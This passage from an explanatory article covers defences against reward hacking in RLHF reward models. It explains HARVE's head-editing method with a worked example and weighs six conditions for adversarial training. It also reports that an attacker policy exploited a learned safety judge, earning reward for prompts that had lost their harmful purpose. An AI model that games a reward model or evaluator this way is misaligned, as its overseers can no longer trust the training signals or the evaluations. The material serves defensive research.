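It starts with pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one, which has similar length and structure but a planted flaw such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For each type of flaw, HARVE takes the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked response and averages the difference in $h$ between the two. This gives a direction associated with that flaw. If $P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by these directions, the new reward head is

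$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and the only hacking direction is $(1, 0)$. A good response with $h = (1, 1)$ scores 7, and a hacked one with $h = (3, 0.5)$ scores 11. Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes $w$ to $(0, 4)$, so the good response scores 4 and the hacked one scores 2. A larger $\alpha$ makes the first weight negative, so the first feature lowers a response's score. Liu's team chose an $\alpha$ above 1 for all eight reward models they tested, so the edited models penalise the hacking directions.

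The team measured how often each model preferred the good response. On the targeted types of flaw, the eight models' results average 62% before the edit and 86% after. The paper's summary gives a somewhat smaller gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same kind of examples reached about 70%. On the other types of flaw, five models improved and three got worse by at most 1.9 points.

HARVE is quick to apply when a developer already has examples of a flaw, but it doesn't search for new flaws. Liu and colleagues did not test the edited reward models inside RLHF, where a policy could learn to exploit any other feature that the reward model scores too highly. Similarly, KataGo's near-immunity to the first cyclic attacker gave it little protection against later ones.

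### The six conditions for a reward model

The first condition, that the perturbation set contains what attackers will do, assumes that such a set exists. An image attacker makes slight changes to a given photograph, but a policy writes its whole response, so there is no original text for it to stay close to. The KL penalty in RLHF only restricts how far the policy moves from the original model on average, so the policy can still write a few responses that the original model would almost never have written. A set of limited edits, like those in the tests by Tamber and colleagues, is easier to search, but nothing confines a policy to such edits.

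The second condition is even harder to meet without a trusted label. An altered photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat", and the rules of Go decide every finished game. But a new response has no such label, and its correct score is what the reward model is supposed to estimate. Adv-RM uses a second reward model in place of a trusted label, which can fail in two ways. If both models overrate long answers, for example, the attacker gets no reward for exploiting that error, so it goes uncorrected. If the second model scores a good response too low, the new training pair trains the target to do the same.

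An attacker trained on a learned judge may also exploit the judge. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an attacker rewarded for getting harmful answers from a chatbot kept earning higher rewards while its prompts lost their harmful purpose. One prompt was meant to obtain a social security number but contained only formatting rules, and the safety evaluator still rewarded it. Training both sides together doesn't remove the need for an outside standard. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that update the reward model against the policy's own responses without new human labels in each round, and warns that the two models may settle on shared errors. It recommends tying the process to outside preferences or maintaining strong adversarial competition.

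The third condition requires the search to find the worst response. Reinforcement learning tends to converge on the first exploit it finds, which is consistent with the lack of variety among Adv-RM's examples. Developers can train several attackers from different starting points, as Tseng's team did in Go, but each attacker requires a full training run.

The fourth condition, reaching a low loss, seems manageable for a particular kind of attack. Adv-RM's own attacker stopped succeeding after two rounds, and training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the error they caused. Training has not made the same progress against plausible word swaps.

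The fifth condition is that the sample represents the distribution, which RLHF undermines by design. The reward model learns from responses written before the policy's training began, and every update moves the policy towards responses that are rarer in that data. Collecting new comparisons in each round helps, provided they come from people or another trusted source.

As for the sixth condition, a reward model's training loss measures whether it ranks pairs correctly, but a policy can go wrong if the reward model overrates just one kind of response. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in robustness. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Adv-RM raised accuracy only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but RLHF stayed stable for much longer. The most strongly trained reward model of Tamber and colleagues had a worse loss on held-out pairs than the ordinary one, yet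 the judge preferred the policies trained with it.
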